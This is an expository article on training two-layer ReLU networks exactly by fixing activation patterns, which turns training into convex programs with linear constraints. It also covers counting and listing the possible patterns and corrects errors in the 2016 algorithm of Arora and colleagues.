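# Guessing ReLU activation patterns to turn non-convex network training into convex programs with linear constraints

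## The training problem and what fixing an activation pattern does to it

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training it means choosing the weights so that the function's outputs come close to known answers on a set of examples. Most networks consist of many units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, u), which returns its input u when u is positive and zero otherwise. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) credits Hahnloser and colleagues with proposing it in 2000, and Nair and Hinton with first applying it to neural networks in 2010. A unit is active on an input when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero.

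Without the kink at zero, a network of any depth would reduce to a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The kink lets a network represent richer functions, but it also makes training hard to do with a guarantee. The usual method, gradient descent, moves the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error. It tends to work well, but Huchette and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed in general to reach the best possible weights.

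Another approach uses the fact that a ReLU has only two pieces. If we fix in advance whether each unit is active on each training example, each maximum becomes either its linear argument or zero. The resulting problem is convex, so standard solvers can find a provably optimal solution. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) built an algorithm on this idea in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*. According to *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Matena and Raffel, 2022), it was the first algorithm for training such networks exactly. Arora and colleagues call the activation pattern a guess in the sense used in the theory of algorithms, meaning that the procedure tries every possible guess and keeps the best result.

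### The network and its training loss

The basic case is the two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and an output that adds up their values with output weights. For an input x with d coordinates it computes

f(x) = α₁ max(0, x·u₁) + … + αₘ max(0, x·uₘ),

where the vector uⱼ holds the weights of unit j and the number αⱼ is its output weight. Units usually also have a bias, a constant that enters the sum before the maximum. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, use the customary device for this: they append a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, and the bias becomes one more entry of uⱼ. The n training inputs, stacked as rows with that column of ones, form the data matrix X.

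The training loss measures how far the outputs lie from the labels y₁, …, yₙ. A common choice is squared error, the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training points. The argument below requires only that the loss be convex in the network's output, so it also covers losses such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)) for classification. A global optimum is a set of weights that minimizes the training loss over all possible weights for the same network.

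### Convex problems, and why this is not one

A function is convex when its value at any point between two others is at most the linear interpolation of its values at those two. A set is convex when it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A convex problem asks for the minimum of a convex function over a convex set. A local optimum is an allowed point with no better allowed point within some small distance of it. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe briefly prove that every local optimum of a convex problem is global. Let f be the objective, and suppose x is locally optimal but some allowed point y has a lower value. The segment from x to y lies inside the allowed set. At a fraction θ > 0 of the way along it, the objective is at most (1 − θ)f(x) + θf(y), which is less than f(x). For small θ that point is arbitrarily close to x, which contradicts the local optimality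 of x.

Three data points are enough to show that ReLU training is not convex. Suppose we fit a single unit max(0, ax + b) to the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 2 and 1, using the sum of squared errors as the loss. The weights a = 0.5, b = 1 give outputs 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and a loss of 1.5. The weights a = 2, b = −1 give outputs 0, 0 and 1 and a loss of 4. If the loss were convex, its value halfway between them, at a = 1.25, b = 0, would be at most the average of these two losses, 2.75, but it is 4.0625.

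The weights a = 2, b = −1 are also a local optimum. A small change to them leaves the unit inactive on the first two points, so those points still contribute 4 to the loss. The third point already fits exactly, so the change can't reduce the loss there either. Gradient descent stops if it reaches these weights, even though other weights give a loss of 1.5.

Local minima that are not global are normal in ReLU network training. In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved that the squared-error loss of a two-layer network with at least two hidden units and one output has infinitely many of them whenever the data points are distinct and no affine function fits the labels exactly. Their construction starts from ordinary linear regression and raises the biases until every unit is active on every training point.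 Small changes to the weights keep all units active, so the network remains affine on the data and cannot improve on the regression. Some networks with units that are inactive on part of the data have a strictly lower loss.

The effect appears with two units on the three-point data. Suppose each unit computes 0.25x + 0.5 and has an output weight of 1. Both units are active on all three points, and their sum is the regression line 0.5x + 1, which has loss 1.5. No nearby weights give a lower loss. But the two-unit network max(0, 2x + 2) − max(0, 3x) fits all three labels exactly.

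Such traps can exist even when a network of the given size can fit the labels. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found them when the labels came from a ReLU network of the same width as the trained one, for widths from 6 to 20. The bad minima became much rarer when the trained network had one extra unit. With two or more extra units, they found none in their experiments, though they allow that some may exist at larger sizes. Extra width therefore helps a great deal in their setting, but the results don't guarantee that it will for an arbitrary dataset.

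### Moving the output weights inside

Before fixing any pattern, it pays to simplify the output layer. For any positive number r, r max(0, u) = max(0, ru): a positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged. One can therefore split each output weight into its sign and its size and push the size into the unit:

α max(0, x·u) = sign(α) max(0, x·w), with w = |α|u.

Arora and colleagues use this identity to restrict the search to output weights of +1 and −1. The network can still represent the same functions, because a unit with output weight 0 contributes nothing and can be replaced by a unit with w = 0 and either output weight.

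The rescaling removes one unknown per unit and also a source of non-convexity. While α and u are both free, the network's output contains their product, which makes the training problem non-convex even where there is no maximum. For example, the function (αu − 1)² is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). After the rescaling only w remains, and an active unit's output is linear in w. Matena and Raffel also get this linearity, by holding the output weights fixed throughout and optimising only the hidden layer.

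The identity preserves the network's output but not the size of its weights. Many training objectives include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and rescaling changes that penalty. For example, the squares of α = 2 and u = 2 sum to 8, while those of the equivalent pair α = 1 and u = 4 sum to 17. Rescaling the output weights to +1 or −1 is therefore guaranteed to leave the objective unchanged only when the objective is the plain training loss. The convex program of 2020 handles weight decay differently.

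### The fixed-pattern program

The activation pattern of a unit is the list of n zeros and ones that records on which training points the unit is active. Write pᵢⱼ = 1 if the guess has unit j active on point i, and pᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise, and let sⱼ be the guessed output sign, +1 or −1. The derivation then treats each unit and each point in turn. Where pᵢⱼ = 1, replace max(0, xᵢ·wⱼ) by xᵢ·wⱼ and add the condition xᵢ·wⱼ ≥ 0. Where pᵢⱼ = 0, replace the maximum by 0 and add the condition xᵢ·wⱼ ≤ 0. These linear inequalities are the sign constraints, and they make the replacement truthful: under them, the linear term or the zero equals what the ReLU really outputs. The result is the fixed-pattern program:

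minimise Σᵢ loss( Σⱼ sⱼ pᵢⱼ (xᵢ·wⱼ), yᵢ ) over w₁, …, wₘ,

subject to xᵢ·wⱼ ≥ 0 where pᵢⱼ = 1, and xᵢ·wⱼ ≤ 0 where pᵢⱼ = 0.

The patterns, signs, inputs and labels are all known here, so the weights are the only unknowns. There are m(d + 1) weights when the units have biases, and they must satisfy nm inequalities.

This program is convex because its objective is convex and its constraints define a convex set. The inner sum, which is the network's output on point i, is linear in the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the weights. Adding the losses of the n points preserves convexity. Each linear inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. With squared error, the program is least squares under linear inequalities, a type of quadratic program, and Boyd and Vandenberghe list quadratic programs among the standard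 convex problems.

Much of the literature writes the sign constraints in matrix form. Let D be the n × n diagonal matrix with one unit's pattern on its diagonal. The constraints become (2D − I)Xw ≥ 0, since 2D − I has +1 on the diagonal for active points and −1 for inactive ones. When they hold, DXw equals max(0, Xw) entry by entry, and Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, say that w matches D. The weight vectors that match a given D form a convex cone, as also noted in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026). The set is a cone because multiplying w by a positive number changes no sign in Xw, so any positive multiple of a matching vector also matches.

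### Why weak inequalities suffice and nothing is left out

The sign constraints allow a ReLU input of exactly zero under either guess, so neighbouring regions share their boundaries and some weights satisfy the constraints of two or more patterns. The loss at those weights is the same under each of these patterns, because both pieces of the ReLU give the same output at zero.

Strict inequalities can leave the program without a solution. In the three-point problem, when only the first point is active, the loss is 5 + (b − a)², where b − a is the unit's output at x = −1. If the constraint were b − a > 0, the loss could get arbitrarily close to 5 but never reach it. The constraint b − a ≥ 0 gives the program a solution because it allows b = a, where the loss is 5.

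Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Training Under Challenge*, prove that the smallest value among the fixed-pattern programs is exactly the global optimum for a layer of ReLU units fitted directly to targets by squared error. The same reasoning applies to a two-layer network if the output signs are guessed along with the pattern. Any weights define a pattern with a 1 where xᵢ·wⱼ is positive, a 0 where it is negative, and either digit where it is zero. The weights satisfy that pattern's sign constraints, so the regions of all patterns together cover the whole space of weights. Any weights that satisfy a pattern's constraints also have the same loss in its program as in the real network. No program can therefore have a value below the global optimum, and the program built from the pattern and signs of an optimal network attains it. For squared error, each feasible program also attains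 its minimum, because its constraints describe a closed region with flat faces.

The solution for a single guess is an actual network, so its loss is an upper bound on the global minimum. Yin and Lesage-Landry take the activation patterns and output signs from a network trained by another method and solve the program for that guess. The trained network is one of the program's allowed solutions, so the result cannot be worse. Proving by this route that the result is the best network overall would require covering the other patterns too.

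### Three points, six patterns

The three-point problem is small enough to solve completely. The unit's arguments at the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are b − a, b and a + b. There are eight lists of three zeros and ones, but ax + b changes sign at most once as x increases, so the unit cannot be active at only the middle point or only the two outer points. This leaves six patterns. Trying the two excluded lists would do no harm, because under weak inequalities they allow only a = b = 0, which has loss 5. For larger datasets, the possible patterns are usually a tiny fraction of all 2ⁿ lists.

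With output sign +1, the six programs are as follows.

| Active points | Sign constraints | Loss under the pattern | Best a, b | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | b − a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | 5 | 0, −1 | 5 |
| third only | b − a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | 4 + (a + b − 1)² | 2, −1 | 4 |
| first only | b − a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | 5 + (b − a)² | −1, −1 | 5 |
| last two | b − a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | (b − 2)² + (a + b − 1)² | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.8 |
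| first two | b − a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | 1 + (b − a)² + (b − 2)² | −0.4, 0.4 | 4.2 |
| all | b − a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | (b − a)² + (b − 2)² + (a + b − 1)² | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 |

The minimum is easy to see in the first three rows, and in several of them many other weights also reach it. When all three points are active, the program is linear regression with constraints. The regression line has slope 0.5 and intercept 1. Its values at the three points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are all positive, so the constraints don't change the solution. The residuals are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 1.5.

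For the pattern "last two", b = 2 and a = −1 make both squares zero, but they give b − a = 3, which violates the constraint b − a ≤ 0. Because the problem is convex, the best allowed point must lie on the boundary of the violated constraint, where a = b. There the loss is (b − 2)² + (2b − 1)², which is smallest at b = 0.8 and equals 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8. The pattern "first two" works the same way. Its unconstrained solution a = b = 2 violates a + b ≤ 0, and on the boundary a = −b the loss 1 + 4b² + (b − 2)² is smallest at b = 0.4, where it equals 4.2.

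The remaining case is output sign −1, where the network's output is never positive. The labels are 0, 2 and 1, so the best it can do is output 0 everywhere, for a loss of 5. The smallest loss over both signs and all patterns is 1.5, and the weights a = 0.5, b = 1 are a global optimum. The local optimum at a = 2, b = −1, where gradient descent could get stuck, is the table's solution for "third only". The six solutions prove that 1.5 is the global minimum, which no number of restarts of gradient descent would do. Yeganegi and colleagues make this comparison on small problems with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. More restarts found the optimum more often, but gave no certificate that it was the optimum.

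Points where the unit is inactive still count towards the loss. If the unit is inactive at x = 0, the output there is 0 and the label is 2, so the point contributes 4. The algorithm listing in Arora and colleagues sums losses only over pairs of a point and a unit active on that point, so an implementation that follows it literally would give the pattern "none" a loss of 0 instead of 5. In the accompanying derivation, the network's output on each point is a sum over the active units, and the loss should be applied to that sum.

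### What goes wrong without the sign constraints

The sign constraints are necessary even though the loss formula already contains the guess. Without them, the program for the pattern "last two" has the solution a = −1, b = 2 with value 0, which appears to be a perfect fit and is far below 1.5. But the real unit computes max(0, −x + 2), which is 3 at x = −1, where both the guessed output and the label are 0. The true loss of these weights is therefore 9, worse than the 5 of a unit that always outputs zero. The pattern "first two" fails in the same way. Its unconstrained value is 1, but the true loss of its weights a = b = 2 is again 9. A search without the constraints would pick "last two", report an optimum of 0 and return a bad network.

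The value 0 is correct for the gated ReLU, which Mishkin and Pilanci treat alongside the ordinary one. In a gated ReLU, a separate vector determines where a unit is active, and the unit's own weights set only its output there. A unit with a gate that opens when x + 0.5 ≥ 0 and weights a = −1, b = 2 outputs 0, 2 and 1, which fits the three points exactly. In an ordinary ReLU, the same weights must determine both where the unit is active and what it outputs, and the sign constraints enforce this.

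### Training error only

Everything so far concerns the error on the training points, but practitioners judge a network on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. Matena and Raffel justify studying the training loss by arguing that performance on the training set tends to be an upper bound on performance on the test set. A low training loss therefore helps a network make good predictions, but even a global optimum does not guarantee them.

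The optimum is also rarely unique, and equally good solutions can disagree away from the data. The two-unit networks max(0, 2x + 2) − max(0, 3x) and max(0, 2 − x) − max(0, −3x) both fit the three points exactly, but at x = −2 the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −2. Mishkin and Pilanci point out that even with weight decay, the training problem can have several solutions that are not mere reorderings of the same units. The experiments in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets* (2021) used deeper networks of width 2,000 on two real datasets, a wine dataset and the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Some of the networks that reached zero training loss had much larger test errors than others that also reached it.

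## How many patterns one unit can produce, and how to list them

In the three-point problem, a single unit could produce only six of the eight lists of zeros and ones. The gap grows with more data. On 100 training points, a unit with two inputs and a bias can produce at most 9,902 of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ lists. Any method that tries every pattern depends on the number of patterns a unit can produce, called P from here on, and on a way to find them without checking every list.

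### Each training point cuts the weight space in two

A unit's weights w can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per weight. For a training point xᵢ, the weights with xᵢ·w = 0 form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if the unit has two weights and a plane if it has three. The unit is active on xᵢ for weights on one side of the hyperplane and inactive for weights on the other. The n training points give n hyperplanes, which cut the weight space into regions. Inside a region no xᵢ·w changes sign, so all its weights produce the same pattern. Any two regions lie on opposite sides of at least one hyperplane, so their patterns differ. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, describe P as the number of regions between hyperplanes perpendicular to the rows of X.

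In the three-point problem, the weights are a and b, and the hyperplanes are the lines b = a, b = 0 and b = −a. These three lines through the origin cut the plane into six sectors, one for each row of the table in the previous section.

The patterns "outer two only" and "middle only" are missing because of a linear relation among the data points. The unit's arguments at the outer points, b − a and a + b, add up to twice its argument b at the middle point, so b cannot have the opposite sign to both.

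The same thing happens whenever n exceeds the rank r of X, the largest number of linearly independent rows. Then c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0 for some coefficients that are not all zero, so c₁(x₁·w) + … + cₙ(xₙ·w) = 0 for every w. A pattern that required xᵢ·w to be positive wherever cᵢ is positive and negative wherever cᵢ is negative would make this sum positive, so no weights can produce it. If all n rows are linearly independent, Xw can be any vector of n numbers, so all 2ⁿ patterns occur.

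Weights that lie on a hyperplane belong to no region, but they satisfy the weak sign constraints of the neighbouring regions. Software that counts a unit as active whenever xᵢ·w ≥ 0 can record extra patterns at such weights. For example, w = 0 always gives the all-ones pattern, even when no region has that pattern. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, exclude w = 0 from their definition for this kind of network.

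### Counting the regions

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The bound on the number of patterns is

P ≤ 2 [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1) ].

The proof adds one hyperplane at a time. Moving w in a direction perpendicular to every row of X does not change Xw, so we can work in the r-dimensional space that the rows span. Let R(n, r) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes through the origin can form in r dimensions.

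Take away one hyperplane H. The other n − 1 form at most R(n−1, r) regions. When H returns, it splits each region that it passes through into two and leaves the rest alone, so the number of new regions equals the number of regions that H passes through. Each of those regions is convex and meets H in a single piece. The number of new regions is therefore the number of pieces into which the other hyperplanes cut H. Since H has r − 1 dimensions, and the others meet it in at most n − 1 hyperplanes through the origin, there are at most R(n−1, r−1) pieces. This gives

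R(n, r) ≤ R(n−1, r) + R(n−1, r−1).

The recursion has two base cases. One hyperplane forms two regions in any dimension. In one dimension, every hyperplane through the origin is the origin itself, so there are two regions for any number of training points. The formula gives 2 in both cases, and it satisfies the recursion with equality because C(n−1, k) = C(n−2, k) + C(n−2, k−1). For the three lines in the plane, the recursion gives 4 + 2 = 6.

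The bound is an equality when every r rows of X are linearly independent, a condition called general position. For points in the plane and a unit with a bias, general position means that no three points lie on a line. Four such points allow 14 patterns. The number falls to 12 if exactly three of the four lie on a line, and to 8 if all four do.

A bias usually raises r by one, because it adds a column of ones to X. It leaves r unchanged if some linear combination of the existing columns is already a nonzero constant, as with indicator columns for mutually exclusive categories that always sum to 1. For n ≥ d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions, r is d without a bias and d + 1 with one.

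Pilanci and Ergen credit the bound to several works, including Cover (1965) and Winder (1966). Cover was interested in classification and asked how many of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points with two classes a linear rule can reproduce. Cover and Efron state the result in terms of inequalities. For n points xᵢ in general position, the formula gives the exact number of ways to choose the signs of all the xᵢ·w so that some w satisfies them. They trace the geometry back to Steiner, who proved the theorem in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any dimension.

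### How large the numbers get

The table gives P for data in general position.

| Training points n | Rank r | Patterns P | All lists, 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 382 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 10 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 3 | 9,902 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 3 | 999,002 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

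For fixed r and large n, the last term of the sum dominates, and P is close to 2nʳ⁻¹/(r−1)!. The number of patterns therefore grows as nʳ⁻¹, which is polynomial in the number of training points but exponential in the rank. Ten times as much data means about 100 times as many patterns at r = 3 and about a billion times as many at r = 10. At n = 100 and r = 10, listing the patterns at a million per second would take 44 days, and storing them at one bit per training point would take 48 terabytes.

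Pilanci and Ergen also give the simpler bound 2r(e(n−1)/r)ʳ, where e ≈ 2.718. It is easier to use in a running-time formula but much looser. For n = 100 and r = 3, it is about 4.3 million, more than 400 times the true maximum. For fixed r, the bound grows as nʳ, while the true maximum grows as nʳ⁻¹.

When the rank r is close to n, considering only producible patterns saves very little. The fraction P/2ⁿ equals the probability of at most r − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is one half when n = 2r, as in the third row of the table. The notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate this probability for large n with a normal distribution. For n = 100, the approximation puts the fraction at about 2% when r = 40 and about 98% when r = 60. A dataset with more input dimensions than training points will often have r = n, which makes every list a producible pattern.

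Wang and colleagues give convolutional networks as an example of small rank. A convolutional unit reads one small image patch at a time, and a 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, so r is at most 9. The small rank limits the exponent, but each patch counts as a training point. With 1,000 images of 100 patches each, n is 100,000 and the bound is about 5 × 10³⁵. Filters that read several colour or feature channels have nine weights per channel, which raises the rank.

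### Which sets of patterns can occur

In general position, n and r determine how many patterns there are but not which ones. In *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) fix the units of a network without biases and ask which units are active together as the input varies. Because x·w is symmetric in x and w, their results for one hidden layer also hold when training points replace the units and weights replace the input.

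One of their theorems, translated in this way, shows that the set of patterns stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the rows of X exactly when every min(n, d) rows are linearly independent. Adding continuous random noise to every entry of X makes this condition hold with probability 1. Data with repeated points or whole-number features can easily violate it, and then a tiny measurement error may add patterns.

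For two weights, Finkel and colleagues completely classify the possible sets of patterns. If no two rows are parallel, each set has 2n patterns. Ignoring differences in how the training points are numbered, there are two possible sets for n = 3, and their formula gives 34 for n = 10 and 13,364 for n = 20. With three rows, one set includes the all-active and all-inactive patterns but lacks two others. The other set lacks only the all-active and all-inactive patterns, and it arises, for example, when the rows point in three directions 120 degrees apart. A bias rules out this second set because the column of ones places every row in the same half-plane.

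### From a count to a list

An exact search requires the patterns themselves as well as their number. A single list of zeros and ones is easy to test with a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The constraints are xᵢ·w ≥ 1 for the points marked active and xᵢ·w ≤ −1 for the others, and some weights w satisfy them exactly when the list is the pattern of some region. The values 1 and −1 are arbitrary, since any weights strictly inside a region can be scaled up to satisfy the constraints.

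For 20 points, testing all 2ⁿ lists this way takes 1,048,576 linear programs, and only 382 of them succeed when r = 3. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018), a statistics paper whose method needs the same kind of list, calls this approach "computationally ridiculous". The approach is reasonable when nearly every list occurs. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (2024) notes that this is common when there are fewer hyperplanes than dimensions.

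Incremental enumeration, which the 2018 paper credits to Rada and Černý, adds the training points one by one, as in the proof of the bound. For every region found so far, it stores the pattern and one point inside the region. Each new training point adds a hyperplane, and the stored point shows one side of it that the region reaches. A linear program then tests whether the region also reaches the other side, and if so, the region splits in two. For 20 points at r = 3, this takes about 2,300 linear programs instead of a million.

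The older standard method is the reverse search of Avis and Fukuda. It starts in a random region and explores the neighbouring ones by repeatedly solving linear programs (*Functional design of efficient and parallelizable combinatorial generators using convolution*, 2025). The patterns of neighbouring regions differ at a single training point, and moving from neighbour to neighbour can reach every region. The work is proportional to n times the number of regions, according to *Polynomially Solvable Instances of the Shortest and Closest Vector Problems* (2015). Incremental enumeration has the same asymptotic complexity, but the 2018 statistics paper reports that it is faster in practice.

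One can also list the patterns without linear programs, by finding where the hyperplanes cross. In general position, any r − 1 of the hyperplanes meet in a line through the origin. At any point on that line other than the origin, xᵢ·w has a definite sign for every other training point, and the r − 1 points whose hyperplanes meet can take any combination of signs in the surrounding regions. For 20 points at r = 3, there are 190 pairs of hyperplanes. Each pair meets in a line that touches eight regions, four around each half of the line. This yields 1,520 patterns, or 382 after removing duplicates.

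This shortcut fails for degenerate data. If more than r − 1 hyperplanes pass through the same line, some combinations of signs around it belong to no region, and the procedure would list patterns that no unit can produce.

### A listing procedure for any data

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give a procedure with a guaranteed running time that doesn't assume general position. It works in the space of inputs, where a unit with a bias divides the training points by a hyperplane v·x = c into a set A on the active side and a set B on the inactive side. Infinitely many hyperplanes produce the same division. Their proof, which adapts an idea of Megiddo's from 1988, selects one with the largest slack s by the linear program

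maximise s over v, c and s,

subject to v·x ≥ c + s for x in A, v·x ≤ c − s for x in B, −1 ≤ vᵢ ≤ 1 for each coordinate i, and s ≥ 0.

The limits on v are needed because otherwise one could keep doubling v, c and s. If a hyperplane separates A from B and no point from either set lies on it, the largest slack is positive.

The program has d + 2 unknowns: the d coordinates of v, the offset c and the slack s. A linear program over a bounded set has an optimal solution at a corner, which is the only point where some d + 2 of the constraints are all tight, meaning they hold with equality. At the best corner, the tight constraints involve at most d + 1 training points, and at least one coordinate of v equals 1 or −1.

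This makes it possible to find the corner without knowing A and B. The procedure tries every way to choose a few training points, assign each to a side, and set a few coordinates of v to 1 or −1. Each choice gives a small system of linear equations. If the system has a unique solution with positive slack, the procedure computes the sign of v·x − c for all n training points, which gives the pattern. It discards candidate hyperplanes that pass through a training point. The procedure finds every pattern with points on both sides, because the tight constraints of that pattern's best corner are among the choices it tries.

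For the inputs −1, 0 and 1, each corner has v = 1 or v = −1 and involves two training points on opposite sides of the boundary, which lies halfway between them. For the pair 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.5. Only the third point is active when v = 1, and the first two are active when v = −1. For the pair −1 and 0, the boundary is at −0.5. The last two points are active when v = 1, and only the first is active when v = −1. The boundary for −1 and 1 passes through the point 0, so the procedure discards it. In the remaining two patterns, either all the points are active or none are. Every point is then on one side of the boundary and the slack has no maximum, so an implementation should add both patterns to the list directly.

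There are at most n^O(d) choices (n raised to a constant multiple of d), and each takes little time. The argument doesn't require general position, because a bounded linear program has an optimal corner for any data. In practice, the procedure does a lot of redundant work, going through 39,520 choices to find 382 patterns for 20 points in the plane. It is useful for its guarantee, but incremental enumeration is probably better for an implementation.

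### The error in the 2016 count

Brand and colleagues wrote this proof partly because they found the corresponding step in Arora and colleagues' 2016 algorithm incomplete. Arora and colleagues had stated, citing a discrete geometry textbook, that a hyperplane can divide n points in d dimensions in at most 2·C(n, d) ways. That bound is too low. For three points in the plane that don't lie on a line, it gives 6, but a line can separate any subset of them from the rest, which makes 8 patterns. The formula with r = 3 also gives 8. Brand and colleagues give the example of n = d, where the 2016 bound is 2 although d points in general position allow all 2ᵈ patterns.

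The same paper also gives a formula for the number of corners of a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments, but it is off by a factor of 2. These corners correspond one to one to patterns. For two perpendicular segments of equal length, the formula gives 2, but the zonotope is a square, which has four corners.

The other gap is that, according to Brand and colleagues, neither the textbook nor a bound Harding published in 1967 gives an efficient way to list the divisions. A 1986 method by Edelsbrunner and colleagues can list them efficiently, but only if the points are in general position, and the points in a training set may not be.

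Neither problem affects the conclusion that the running time is polynomial in n for fixed d and m. Arora and colleagues went on to use only the weaker statement that there are at most nᵈ divisions when d ≥ 2, and this is true for any n ≥ 2. In two dimensions the correct maximum is n² − n + 2, which is at most n². For higher dimensions, the recursion carries the bound upwards: if it holds for n − 1 points in d and in d − 1 dimensions, then n points in d dimensions allow at most

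(n−1)ᵈ + (n−1)ᵈ⁻¹ = n(n−1)ᵈ⁻¹ ≤ nᵈ

divisions. The procedure of Brand and colleagues supplies the list in n^O(d) time. All hidden units of a two-layer network receive the same training points, so the algorithm has to make this list only once, whatever the width of the network.

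## 2016 onwards: exact training by trying every combination of patterns

Once the patterns are listed, exact training is a finite search. The algorithm that Arora and colleagues published in 2016 takes n training points, a convex loss and the number of units m, and returns weights that achieve the lowest training loss possible for a two-layer network with m units.

### The search, step by step

1. List the P patterns that one unit can produce on the training points.
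2. Choose an output sign, +1 or −1, for each of the m units.
3. Choose a pattern from the list for each unit. Several units may have the same pattern.
4. Solve the fixed-pattern program for these choices and note its minimum and the weights that reach it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 2ᵐ choices of signs and all Pᵐ choices of patterns, and return the weights with the lowest loss.

Take the three-point problem again, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and labels 0, 2 and 1, but with two units. There are six patterns, so the search covers 6² × 2² = 144 programs. One of them gives the first unit the sign +1 and the pattern "last two", and the second unit the sign −1 and the pattern "third only". Both units are inactive on the first point, whose label is 0, so that point costs nothing. The program is to minimise

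(b₁ − 2)² + (a₁ + b₁ − a₂ − b₂ − 1)²

under the sign constraints. The weights a₁ = b₁ = 2, a₂ = 3 and b₂ = 0 satisfy the constraints and make both squares zero. They give the network max(0, 2x + 2) − max(0, 3x), the perfect fit seen earlier. The search could stop there, because squared error cannot be negative.

The programs don't depend on each other, so different processors can solve them at the same time. Each processor needs only the list of patterns and the best result so far.

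### The error in the printed objective

An implementer should not copy the objective in step 4 from the paper. In the notation used here, Arora and colleagues print it as

Σᵢ Σⱼ loss( sⱼ (xᵢ·wⱼ), yᵢ ), where the inner sum runs over the units active on point i.

The correct objective is

Σᵢ loss( Σⱼ sⱼ pᵢⱼ (xᵢ·wⱼ), yᵢ ).

The printed version omits the loss of points on which no unit is active, as the one-unit example showed. With two or more units, it also wrongly penalizes each active unit's distance from the label separately, when only the sum of the units has to match it. In the two-unit example, the first unit contributes 2 and 4 on the last two points, and the second unit contributes −3 on the third point. The sum matches every label, but the printed objective is (2 − 2)² + (4 − 1)² + (−3 − 1)² = 25.

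The fault also appears when every unit is active on every point. With two units of sign +1, the printed objective makes each unit fit the regression line 0.5x + 1 by itself. The network then outputs twice that line and has a loss of 5, although a loss of 1.5 is possible.

The derivation is sound, so the slip doesn't affect the theorem. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) gives the program with the loss applied to the sum.

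### Why the result is a global optimum

As shown earlier, any network's rescaled weights satisfy the constraints of the program for its signs and patterns and give the same loss. The search solves all of these programs, so no network with m units can have a lower loss than the best solution it finds.

The argument needs a complete list of patterns, because the optimum may occur only under a missing one. It also needs each program to have a minimum. This holds for squared error and the hinge loss, but the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), can approach zero as the weights grow without reaching it, in which case a solver can only get close to the lowest value.

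### Running time

There are 2ᵐ choices of signs. For d ≥ 2 a unit can produce at most nᵈ patterns, so there are at most nᵈᵐ choices of patterns for m units. Each choice leads to a convex program with m(d + 1) unknowns and nm inequalities, which takes time polynomial in n, d and m. Multiplying the three gives the bound of Arora and colleagues:

2ᵐ nᵈᵐ poly(n, d, m).

*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) describes the algorithm as "simple and elegant" and as polynomial-time when the dimension d is constant. The number of units m must also be constant, because the exponent contains the product md.

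For 20 points in the plane and three units with biases, P is 382 and the search solves 382³ × 8 = 445,943,744 programs, which is close to the bound 2ᵐ nᵈᵐ of 512 million. Each program is small, with nine unknowns and 60 inequalities. The table shows how the number of programs grows for data in general position, and its times assume a thousand programs per second.

| Training points n | Inputs d | Units m | Programs | Time |
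|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 764 | under 1 second |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 583,696 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 445,943,744 | 5 days |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 11 years |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 392,198,416 | 4.5 days |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 7.8 × 10¹² | 246 years |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 7.7 × 10¹² | 243 years |

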